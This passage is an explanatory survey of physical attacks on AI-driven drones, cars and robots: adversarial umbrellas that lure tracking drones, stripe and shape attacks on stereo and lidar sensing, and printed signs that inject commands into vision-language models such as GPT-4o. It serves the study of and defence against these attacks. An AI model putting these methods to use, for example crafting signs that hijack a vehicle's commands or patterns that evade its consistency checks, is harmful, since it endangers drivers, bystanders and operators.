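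Ten flights are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, wrote that the umbrella can take "consistent, deliberate control" of a drone's flight path. That claim is too strong, because the umbrella brought the Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres in only three flights.

Only one of the group's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. It had the unstaged MixFormer pattern, which looks like a person. The stages improved results on known trackers but made the patterns transfer worse. On trackers other than the one they were computed for, staged patterns averaged 4.0% and unstaged ones 13.1%, with the person-like pattern highest at 18.2%. The 100% success rate at arm's length and the success against commercial drones therefore came from different umbrellas. A reader could easily miss this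 in the press release (UC Irvine, 2026), which describes the staged strategy alongside the tests on commercial drones.

This also helps explain why the Mini 4 Pro never came within arm's length. Getting that close from 12 metres requires a k of about 0.04, which patterns without stages had failed to produce even on known trackers. From 2 metres, a k of 0.25 is enough. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack tracker checks that the Mini 4 Pro has, and DroneXL points out that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors. Both factors may have contributed, but the starting distances could account for much of the difference.

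The group showed that the pattern mattered. The drones did not react to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests, nor to a printed umbrella with a similar range of colours to the adversarial one. The title of Magill (2026), *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, is therefore misleading, since an ordinary umbrella does not draw the drone in.

It is less clear how much of the pattern had to be computed. The umbrella itself hides the real person, so the pattern only has to give the tracker a smaller "person" to follow. A picture of a person might do that without any gradient-based optimization. The group compared its patterns with photographs on research trackers but reports no such comparison on the commercial drones. The strip of tape that fooled two Teslas makes this possibility worth taking seriously.

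Xie and colleagues informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, an article on Military.com, a DJI spokesperson confirmed that the company had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, because DJI's products "are not intended for military purposes". The statement does not address the tracking weakness or mention a fix. HoverAir does not appear to have replied publicly.

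### Consistency checks

An obvious defence is to compare the tracker's output with other evidence. The bounding box around a person is usually tall and narrow, the person inside it has arms and legs, and both the person and the drone should move plausibly. An attacker can cause one wrong output more easily than several that agree, so the drone could treat a mismatch as a sign that something is wrong.

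Xie and colleagues tested three published defences built on this idea:

- PercepGuard looks at the shape and movement of the box over the last ten frames and classifies the kind of object that would produce them. If the answer isn't a pedestrian, it raises an alarm.
- VOGUES runs a separate person detector and a model that locates the body's joints, and checks whether they agree with the tracker and whether the joints move like those of a real person.
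- VisionGuard predicts the vehicle's own speed from its recent movement and looks for large differences between the prediction and the actual speed.

PercepGuard and VOGUES can each detect an attack that doesn't account for them, but an attacker can search for a pattern that also passes their checks. To get past PercepGuard, the group required the false box to have a person's proportions. For VOGUES, the group searched for a pattern that would both fool the detector and reproduce the pose the person held just before opening the umbrella. The table gives the average alarm rates on recorded videos.

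| | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | no figure | 66.3% |
| Pattern that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern adapted to the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost stopped working once the attacker took it into account. The adaptation did little to weaken the attack, since the average digital score rose slightly, from 53.6% to about 57%.

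VOGUES failed differently, still raising an alarm for the adapted pattern about half the time but even more often for an ordinary umbrella. Xie and colleagues argue that a usable defence must tolerate ordinary umbrellas, because the trackers could mostly follow a person behind one.

The rate of false alarms that a user can accept depends on what the drone is used for and what it does after an alarm. If the drone stops approaching and waits, someone filming a bike ride loses a few seconds of video to a false alarm, which seems acceptable if the rule keeps the drone from hitting them. A police drone with the same rule would be easy to escape, because a suspect could stop it from closing in by opening any umbrella.

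The VisionGuard result rests on less evidence. The group ran it in a simulator with one normal sequence for training, one for testing and one attack, each about 13 seconds long. No alarm threshold detected the attack, even those at which normal flight set off the alarm. This is probably because the drone under attack moves smoothly, much as it would if the person were walking away. VisionGuard was designed for attacks on detectors, which tend to work in some frames and fail in others, whereas a tracker's output is steadier.

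All of this assumes that the attacker knows which defence the drone uses. The group did not test the adapted patterns on commercial drones. The umbrella that worked on those drones used an unadapted pattern, so a simple check might have caught it. Consistency checks make attacks harder, particularly for someone who can't inspect the software, but they offer only weak protection against someone who can.

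A better check would use something the pattern can't change. If a drone is at a known height h above flat ground and the person's feet appear at an angle a below the horizon, the horizontal distance between them is h/tan(a). At a height of 5 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, that is about 8.7 metres, whatever the size of the box. An umbrella that hides the feet would make this estimate less accurate, but its position in the image would still show that the drone was getting close. DroneXL suggests comparing the camera with satellite positioning, motion sensors or depth sensors, although attackers can mislead some depth sensors too.

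Retraining or filtering looks less promising for now. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or mathematically guaranteed defence designed for single-object trackers. One method cleans each frame with repeated gradient calculations, but they consider it too slow for a drone, which may lose its target if the tracker falls behind.

### Why the setting suits the attacker

A person holding an umbrella has more control than a roadside attacker over when and how the camera sees the pattern. They can watch the drone, choose the moment, and keep the pattern pointed at the camera as the drone approaches. In the group's simulations, the patterns lost little of their effect when the aim was off by 10 degrees and became much less effective only at around 30 degrees.

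The drone's movement also helps the attack, because each metre it flies towards the umbrella makes the pattern larger and clearer in the image. A car, by contrast, drives past a sign. The size of the tracker's search area depends on the last box it produced, so once that box has shrunk to the umbrella, the search area shrinks too and other people are more likely to fall outside it. In one of the group's videos, someone walked close by the umbrella and the tracker stayed on the pattern.

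A human pilot could notice the drone coming too close, but these functions are meant to work without anyone steering. Even an attentive pilot would have little time to react. At the speeds recorded on the Mini 4 Pro's controller, the drone covers 6 metres in about 1.1 seconds, less than half the 2.5 seconds that the road-patch study allowed for a driver to react.

Bystanders are unlikely to interfere. In a survey, Xie and colleagues showed 200 people in the United States a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. Of the 200 participants, 116 did not notice the umbrella, and only 19 paid it special attention. The group then showed them its own umbrella beside eight commercial ones. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, tying it for third, and 10 people chose it as the most suspicious.

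That last figure may understate an attacker's risk of arousing suspicion, because participants had to choose the most suspicious umbrella. The ten don't include anyone who distrusted the pattern but distrusted another umbrella more. A police officer watching the drone's video would also be more likely to object than the participants were, because the officer would see the suspect turn and aim a strangely patterned umbrella at the camera.

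Distance limits the attack more than suspicion does. Xie and colleagues designed it for drones within 20 metres, the usual limit for following people with consumer models, although some patterns still worked on research trackers at 30 or 40 metres. A person has to notice the drone before pointing the umbrella at it. The researchers mention a police drone whose zoom camera can read a licence plate from about 250 metres, and someone followed from that far away might never know. A drone with a zoom lens may also be able to enlarge the shrunken box by zooming in instead of flying closer.

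### Police drones and stalkers' drones

In most attacks in this field, the attacker is clearly in the wrong, but a person who uses an umbrella against a drone may not be. Xie and colleagues discuss both a suspect escaping from the police and someone whose former partner is following them with a drone.

A suspect or smuggler gains more by drawing the drone in than by making it lose its target, because an operator can select a lost target again. A captured drone is out of service, and its captor can take it apart to look for further weaknesses. Shaoyuan Xie, the study's lead author, said in UC Irvine's announcement that if such drones are this easy to take over, people should reconsider operating them in public or in critical security and law-enforcement settings. The tests support this concern for drones that approach a person without supervision. They are weaker evidence about police drones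 in general, because the group tested only three consumer models and an officer who notices the attack can switch off tracking and fly by hand.

Capturing the drone could give a stalking victim evidence. Its flight logs might identify the pilot, who could be far away and otherwise impossible to trace. Alfred Chen, who leads the group, told Magill that the discovery is a "double-edged sword" and that it could lead to products for people being watched by drone.

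Such a product would need to be more reliable than the umbrella in these tests. The victim would have to be carrying it when the drone appeared, and it would not work if the stalker was steering the drone by hand. Drawing a drone closer is also risky. The group reports that some of the collisions happened at high speed, and the victim would be behind the umbrella.

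## Objects that mislead distance sensing

Each attack described so far misled a single camera, and a common reply is that a vehicle with a second sensor would catch the error. Suppose a pattern hides an obstacle from the camera in 60% of frames, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misses the same obstacle in 2%. If the errors are independent, both sensors miss it in only 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2%, of frames. In general, though,

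P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera does).

The last term stays at 2% only if the two sensors' errors are independent. An attacker who finds one object that misleads both sensors can raise the term towards 100%.

A single flat image doesn't directly show distance. The drones in the previous section estimated it from the size of a bounding box, and an umbrella misled them by making the box too small. Stereo cameras and lidar measure distance in other ways, each with its own weakness.

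### How two cameras measure distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, B metres apart. Take a point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left lens. If the focal length is f pixels, the point appears f·X/Z pixels right of centre in the left image and f·(X − B)/Z in the right image. The difference is the shift d between the two images:

d = f·B/Z, so Z = f·B/d.

If two stereo cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and are 0.12 metres apart, a shift of 14 pixels between their images means a distance of 700 × 0.12 / 14 = 6 metres. Distant objects shift less, and, as *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022) notes, accuracy falls with distance. At 42 metres the shift is only 2 pixels, so an error of one pixel changes the estimate to 28 or 84 metres.

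To find the shift, the software must match a point in one image to its counterpart in the other. It compares a small area of the left image with areas along the same row of the right image and keeps the shift with the lowest C, a measure of how much the two areas differ. A blank wall has too little detail to compare, so some stereo cameras project a pattern onto the scene.

Stripes cause the opposite problem, because they offer too many good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

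C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·p),

where x is the pixel, p is the number of pixels after which the pattern repeats, and n is any whole number. Suppose a striped surface 6 metres away repeats every 7 pixels. The correct shift is 14 pixels, but 21 and 7 match almost equally well. A match that is one stripe off gives 4 metres or 12.

The error also stays proportional when the distance changes. At 12 metres, the true shift is 7 pixels and the stripes repeat every 3.5, so the false matches give 8 or 24 metres, again two-thirds or twice the true distance. Stripes keep this ratio without any computation, whereas it is difficult to compute a sticker that works at many sizes. The stripes fail only when the camera can no longer separate them, as at 24 metres, where they would repeat every 1.75 pixels and blur into grey.

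### The stripe study

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used this ambiguity to control the distance that a stereo system reports. The attacker puts a simple repeating pattern on a real obstacle and needs no machine learning or model weights, although choosing the size of the error presumably requires some knowledge of the camera's geometry. *DoubleStar* attacked stereo matching in 2021 by aiming beams of light at the cameras.

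A perfectly regular pattern would match equally well at several distances. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how cameras sample a scene into pixels and to calibration, which aligns the two images. Small differences from these steps could make a false match score better than the true one, which would explain how an attacker can influence the distance the software chooses.

The group tested two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, and three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch. They also tested SGM-DDC, which combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, the pattern could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. These are maximum errors for one camera, so they don't show how large a typical error would be.

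In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The group also tested the attack at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA simulator. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release, describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. Because the pattern is projected light rather than a physical object, an attacker can easily switch it on for half a second. A printed panel would stay in view for longer but could not appear suddenly in front of a car that had already measured the distance correctly.

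Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly to the vehicles behind. Making an obstacle appear 20 metres too far away is more worrying, because the car might brake too late.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out in the release that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if they think an attack is unlikely, and they could look for such errors in recordings of ordinary driving.

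It is less clear how small the pattern can be. According to the University of Florida, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But when *DepthVanish* simply repeated a pattern inside a patch 7 metres away, the model still predicted a distance of 7.1 metres. Repetition over the whole image had worked in earlier attacks, but inside a small patch it did not create enough ambiguity. The patch's edges don't repeat, so they may have helped the model find the correct match. The two findings come from different patterns and systems, so both can be true, but a few stripes on an object will not necessarily fool every stereo camera.

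Other researchers have gone back to designing the pattern. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an entire object in a computed texture that makes it appear as far away as the background. In tests, the texture led a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. In each test for *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle drove towards printed patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and recorded about 144 pairs of images. The tests had no lidar to measure the true distance and relied on an estimate from the images, so errors in that estimate would also affect the results.

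Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed software that uses matching scores to detect and suppress false depths. On an ordinary surface, one shift should score clearly better than the rest, but on stripes several score about the same. For neural networks, they changed the models to respond differently to repeating patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors.

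This remedy addresses the cause, and it should help with fences as well as attacks. But a car that rejects a distance still has to decide how to respond to the object. If it assumes the object is near, stripes can still make it brake, and if it ignores the object, the attacker has succeeded in hiding it. An attacker who knows the rule may also look for a pattern that gives one clear but false match, much as an attacker could adapt the umbrella patterns to consistency checks.

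### One object, two sensors

A lidar measures distance without matching images. It sends out a laser pulse, measures the time t until the reflection returns, and computes the distance as c·t/2, where c is the speed of light. Stripes printed on a panel don't change that time. A driving system that combines camera and lidar, an arrangement called sensor fusion, should therefore resist most of the patterns described so far.

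In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption behind this defence, that an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at once. They wanted a car to fail to detect an obstacle in its lane and hit it.

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. Laser pulses can create false lidar readings, but combining them with stickers would require two attacks with precise timing. Cao and colleagues changed the object's shape instead, because shape affects both where laser pulses land and how the object appears in camera images. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until it looked worn or slightly broken, without changing its colours.

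The attacker knows the perception software and has camera and lidar recordings of the target road. The search looks for the shape S′ that minimises

average over t of [ Lₐ(t(S′)) + λ·Lᵣ(S′, S) ],

where no surface point may move more than a set distance from its place on the original object S. Here t is a random rotation and change of position, as in expectation over transformation. Lₐ measures how confidently the system detects the object, and Lᵣ keeps the surface smooth enough to print and above the road.

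The group attacked two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware.AI, which run separate networks for camera and lidar and combine the detections by fixed rules. For these systems, Lₐ is the sum of the two networks' confidence scores. If neither network detects the object, the rules have nothing to combine.

Lidar software made the gradient hard to compute. It divides space into cells and gives the network summaries such as the number of points in each cell. Moving a point slightly within a cell does not change the count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the hard boundary with a smooth one. For a cell one unit wide and a point u units from its centre along one axis, the weight is

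½ − ½·tanh(μ·(|u| − ½)).

When μ is large, the weight is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, with a steep slope between. Multiplying the weights for the three axes gives a soft count that the search can follow. In the group's worked example, a point added only 0.504 to its own cell's count with straight-line weights, but about 1 with the new weights.

The group tested the result with increasingly complete arrangements, though none combined a real car, both sensors and a full-scale road.

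| Test | Sensors and object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three object types | Recorded data with a computer-rendered object | Over 91% success |
| Vehicle with a lidar | Real lidar and a 3D-printed object | Lidar missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road | Real camera and lidar, 3D-printed object | Both missed it at 85% to 90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo car in a simulator | Simulated | Collision in all 100 runs, against none with a normal cone |

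The miniature test is the most informative about fusion because it used a physical object with both sensors. The formula at the start of this section implies that the lidar missed the object at 85% or more of the positions, even if the camera missed it at all of them. Designing one shape to fool both networks removed most of the protection that a second sensor should give.

Computing the shape required detailed knowledge of both networks. When the group tried a shape on a fusion algorithm it hadn't been computed for, success fell to about 75% on average, which is still high. The study refutes the claim that fusion makes an attack impossible. It is weaker evidence about any particular driverless car in 2026, because the algorithms all came from open research or open-source projects and makers have had five years to change their systems since.

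A separate emergency braking system might still prevent the crash, particularly one based on radar or ultrasound, which Cao and colleagues did not attack. But they cite a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time, and say that a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind.

Misleading a lidar alone may take less effort. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors, which are cheap and need no electronics. A mirror deflects the lidar's pulse, so the lidar may receive no reflection, or one that has travelled further and seems to come from behind the mirror. A camera may also record a misleading reflection, so both sensors could make the same error even without a computed shape.

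### Ghost cars from a single camera

Some systems detect objects in three dimensions using only cameras. Their networks have learned from training data to estimate a vehicle's distance from its appearance in the image. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues used a flat poster on the road to make such networks detect a vehicle where there was none. This group, from Xi'an Jiaotong University, is not the one that tested sign recognition in production cars.

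An earlier poster by some of the researchers behind AdvRoad worked well but looked out of place. AdvRoad trains a generator to make posters that cause false detections, and a second network to distinguish those posters from over 2,000 drone photographs of real road surfaces, so the generator learns to make them look like asphalt. A search then adjusts the generator's random input to suit a particular scene, which raised the success rate on one detector from 23.4% to 62.6%.

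The group digitally placed the 2-by-4-metre posters 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. The table shows how often three of the six tested detectors reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

| Detector | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

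On BEVDet4D, a photograph of a vehicle was almost as effective as the computed poster. AdvRoad's main advantage there is disguise, since a driver would notice a life-size picture of a car on the road. The disguise makes the attack less effective, as the earlier, more conspicuous poster reached 91% on BEVDet. But when the group trained the detectors on examples of each attack, the earlier poster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad, which can produce many different posters, still reached about 20%.

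For the physical test, the group printed a poster on banner fabric and trained a detector for its own camera. The detector reported a ghost object in 49.4% of attempts in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. The group did not test whether a vehicle would brake, and notes that a driving system may dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. A car at 40 km/h closes from 10 metres to 7 in 0.27 seconds, or about five frames at 20 frames per second. At the sunlit rate, the ghost would appear in two or three of those frames, and it is unclear whether a driving system would act on that many.

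A lidar would measure a flat road at the poster's position. The group used one in its physical test, but only to label real objects in the training data. Whether a lidar would protect a car from the ghost depends on how the car combines data from its sensors.

### Tape and scratches

An attacker can also alter the sensor itself. Researchers from Munich presented such an attack at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, in August 2026. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker places tape over a car's lidar or camera. Both are accessible from outside, and Laskov doubts that many owners check them.

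The main limitation is that an attacker needs access to each car to tape it, and an inspection or a wash might end the attack. But the tape travels with the car and can affect it on any road. A fleet operator could check its cars' sensors before every trip more easily than it could inspect every road.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines similar damage to a commercial stereo camera, with one lens scratched and the other clean. Where the scratch produced a streak in the image, the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. The clean lens did not prevent the error, because a stereo camera needs both images for each measurement. The study suggests that a defence will probably have to inspect the optical path instead of the depth output.

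### When a second sensor helps

Adding a second sensor makes an attack harder if the sensor measures something the original attack doesn't change. Lidar, for example, measures distance, which a printed pattern doesn't alter. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), a study of attacks on single sensors in multi-sensor vehicles, found that camera-only attacks had limited effect. It also identified lidar as a critical component, meaning that the rest of the system could not easily compensate if it failed. Adding a sensor helps less if the software relies on it too heavily.

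| Added source | What it makes harder | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera for stereo | Printed pictures that imitate depth | Repeating patterns, or damage to either lens |
| Lidar beside a camera | Stickers, stripes and flat posters | A shape or mirror that misleads both |
| Separate radar or ultrasonic braking | Objects designed only against camera and lidar | A stop that comes too late or causes a crash behind |
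| Detailed map | False signs and lane lines | Temporary obstacles that are not on the map |

The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the sensors. If a car brakes when either its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle but only one to make a false obstacle appear. A road poster could then stop the car even while the lidar correctly measures flat ground. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the poster fails, but an attacker can hide a real obstacle by fooling only the camera, so neither rule makes both attacks harder.

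Camera and lidar data can also agree on a false distance. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that uses lasers to add lidar points consistent with the camera's view. A camera gives an object's direction but little direct information about its distance, so false points anywhere along that direction can appear to belong to the object. The attack needed no knowledge of the models' internals and worked on six perception designs, some using lidar alone and others combining it with a camera. All six treated points in line with a detected object as coming from that object.

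*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates how likely the sensors are to disagree, and separate tracking for each sensor before the system combines the results. This preserves any disagreement, so the car can slow down early while it collects more evidence, instead of choosing between full braking and none. The approach would help against a poster or a striped panel that misleads only the cameras. It would not help against the misshapen cone, because both sensors would miss it, leaving the monitor no disagreement to detect.

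## Printed signs and patches against robots run by vision-language models

The objects described so far imitate something, such as a lane line or a standing person, or keep a model from detecting something. Developers have begun to connect drones, cars and robots to vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. If the model can read, an attacker can use words on a sign in the camera's view to affect what the machine does next, and the sign doesn't have to resemble anything else.

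Developers can't collect training images for every unusual situation, so they have good reason to want a model that can read. For example, someone directing traffic around roadworks may hold up a board unlike anything in a sign detector's training data. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions videos of driverless cars struggling with such people. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested what happens when an attacker makes the board. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a machine in the physical world.

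### How a sign reaches the language model

Let I be the camera image and p the prompt, the text in which the developer sets out the task. The model computes

y = L(V(I), T(p)).

The image encoder V turns the picture into a list of vectors, T does the same for the words of the prompt, and the language model L generates the answer y from both lists. The same model therefore processes a sentence on a wall and a sentence from the developer, and nothing in the formula marks which of them has authority. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material the model processes instead of typing them in.

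In a driving system run by a vision-language model, the model outputs a short command such as "stop" or "turn left", which ordinary control software carries out. An attacker who changes this command changes the vehicle's plan, whereas the false road signs in earlier sections could only make a detector report a sign type from its fixed list.

### Choosing the words and the colours

The attacker in this study can place a printed sign in view but can't touch the vehicle or its software. They don't know the model's weights, but they can send the model images and record its answers, as any customer of a commercial online model can. They also know the task and the developer's prompt. Knowing the prompt is the strongest assumption, though Burbano and colleagues say that product documentation often discloses such information and that it can leak.

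Signs with the obvious words often fail. In one of the group's examples, a car had stopped for pedestrians, and signs with two different instructions to drive on had no effect. One of them worked after the group changed only its colours.

The group therefore searched for the wording w and the colours c together. The search maximises

the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, w, c)) = y*,

where f is the whole model, g adds the sign to an image, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. To narrow the choice of words, a second language model suggests short phrases. A program adds each phrase to the images, counts how often the target model answers y*, and returns the score, so that later suggestions can build on the ones that worked. This produces a list of about ten phrases. The program then tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best, and draws the next batch mostly from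 similar combinations.

Scoring each sign on many images favours one that works from more than one viewpoint, much as expectation over transformation did for stickers. When the group designed a separate sign for each landing image, the success rate on those images rose to 84.35%. On new images, these signs succeeded only 48.44% of the time, compared with about 71% for a sign designed for many images at once.

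These attacks do not need gradients. The group also used the weights of an open model to adjust the colours and position of the text, but the results were not significantly better. The need for access to a model's weights limits most patch attacks, but such access seems to matter little for written signs.

### Landing, driving and tracking

The group tested two general-purpose models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, whose weights are public. There were three tasks:

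- **Landing:** A drone has to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** The model answers a series of questions about images from a car's six cameras and then gives a command. The questions come from DriveLM, a research system for driving, and the group chose street scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision.
- **Tracking:** A drone searches for a particular police car with CloudTrack, a system in which a detector finds the cars and a vision-language model decides which one fits the description. The attacker puts lettering on a different car.

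The table gives the share of images in which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | GPT-4o, images used in the search | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL2.5, new images | InternVL2.5, new images without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for GPT-4o, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in at most 2.1% of the new images, so the signs caused nearly all of its errors. The driving result for InternVL2.5 overstates the signs' effect, because that model gave the attacker's answer in a third of the images even without a sign.

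GPT-4o is the stronger of the two models, and the signs affected it more. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better text recognition. A model can't act on a distant sign it can't read, so better text recognition may make this attack easier.

The tracking result is the highest in the table, but it may be the weakest evidence of a flaw in the model. The lettering was the police department's name, and a person looking for that department's car might also pick the one with its name on it. Mobileye made a similar point about the altered speed-limit sign. SceneTAP, an earlier method that picks its text in a single attempt, already reached 77% on the tracking task with GPT-4o. It reached only 6.3% on the landing task, so most of the success there came from the search.

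Passers-by can also read a sign written in English, which is a drawback for an attacker. The group showed individual examples of GPT-4o following signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Many people in an American city read Spanish, but an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby understand.

### A simulated drone and a small robot car

The group ran the landing task in a closed loop in AirSim, a drone simulator. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof in every run. With a sign on the debris-covered roof stating that it was safe to land, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

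This system-level rate is higher than the 72.8% for single images, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different rooftops and simulators. Published stop-sign stickers, by contrast, lost nearly all their effect when researchers tested them on a whole simulated car. A plausible reason for the difference is that a choice between two roofs may depend on very few answers from the model, with no tracker to filter out a wrong one.

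For the physical test, the group printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car in a hallway, on another robot vehicle or beside it. The car's camera took the pictures in good and poor light. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The figures for InternVL2.5 were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively.

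These figures measure the model's output, because the group scored its command for each picture. They are good evidence that the effect survives printing, distortion and bad light. The group tested no production car, and for the driving task it used general-purpose models with DriveLM's questions instead of a model that a car maker had trained for driving. The study therefore doesn't show that a sign could redirect any car on sale.

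### A patch in place of words

Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, this time against LLaVA, an open model whose weights they used. A patch covering 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the rooftop, made the model give the attacker's answer in 10% of cases. A patch covering 64% of the image raised this to 40%, but one that size would attract attention. These results are only loosely comparable with those for signs, because the target model was different and the patch method was basic.

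Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, designed a better patch for vision-language models in driving. The attacker wants the model to describe or react to something that isn't there, such as a stop sign, and has no access to the model itself. They use several image encoders that they do have as surrogates. An image generator first draws a target picture I* that matches the false description. The search then looks for a patched image I′ that minimises

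Σᵢ [1 − cos(φᵢ(I′), φᵢ(I*))],

where φᵢ(I) is the list of numbers by which encoder i summarises an image, and cos is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. The sum is small when the patched street scene and the target picture look alike to the encoders. A second term does the same for smaller regions of the image. If the target model has an encoder that works in a similar way, its language model receives a misleading summary and describes the wrong scene.

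Guo and colleagues also automate the placement of the patch. A language model picks a surface in the scene where someone could plausibly attach it, and the search then adjusts the patch's outline. They digitally added patches to 992 photographs of scenes without stop signs, taken from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The table compares their method's success rates on six models with those of DAPatch, an older patch method, and FOA-Attack, a recent one that also matches encoder summaries.

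| Model | DAPatch | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 8.8% | 30.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 2.4% | 33.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

The older patch had almost no effect on these models. Most of the improvement came from matching encoder summaries, an idea that FOA-Attack already used, and PhysPatch's own additions contributed one to eight percentage points. Even so, a patch computed without access to GPT-4o fooled it in two scenes out of five. The search simulated changes of viewpoint, but these rates are for image files, not for printed patches on a real street.

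Against GPT-4o, printed words succeeded 81.8% of the time on the driving task, compared with 40.3% for the patch. The two studies defined success differently, so the comparison is rough. The gap does fit the difference in method, since printed words only have to be legible, while the patch has to make an encoder the attacker has never seen produce a false summary.

### How a patch moves a robot arm

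A vision-language model that outputs "turn left" needs other software to convert the answer into movement, while a vision-language-action model outputs the movement commands directly. At each step, it takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the can" and outputs seven numbers. Three are small changes in the position of the robot's hand, three are small rotations, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes the next step.

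OpenVLA, a widely used open model of this type, is built on a language model, which generates text by choosing from a fixed list of word pieces. To let the model choose movements in the same way, its developers divided the range of each number that describes a movement into 256 bins, and the model picks one bin for each number.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested production cars, explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* why the usual attack on a classifier is poorly suited to robot models. A wrong label is a serious error for an image classifier, but a robot model that outputs a number by choosing a bin is barely wrong if it chooses the bin next to the right one. If the number ranges from −1 to 1, neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.008.

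Their search therefore aims for large errors. For each number, it first finds whichever end of the range is further from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.2, the far end is −1. The model assigns a probability P_b to every bin b, with value v_b, and the search minimises

(Σ_b P_b·v_b − v_far)².

The sum inside the brackets is the average movement that the model's probabilities imply. Using the average gives the search a smooth gradient, because moving probability even a few bins towards the far end reduces the loss. Wang and colleagues also designed a patch that turns the hand away from its correct direction, and another that holds chosen numbers at a fixed value. When that value is zero, the hand stops moving along the chosen axis.

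Errors build up much as they did for the car driving over the road patch, because the robot's next image also contains the patch, which keeps the model from correcting the drift.

### Simulated arms and real ones

Wang and colleagues tested their patches on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, with 500 attempts for each of four groups of tasks. The table gives the average failure rate. They made the patches using either simulated data or recordings of real robots, but every attempt in the table took place in the simulator, including those in the last column, which the paper labels "physical".

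| Patch | From simulated data | From recordings of real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Hand as far from its correct position as possible | 100% | 100% |
| Hand in the wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Hand position held still | 100% | 86.6% |

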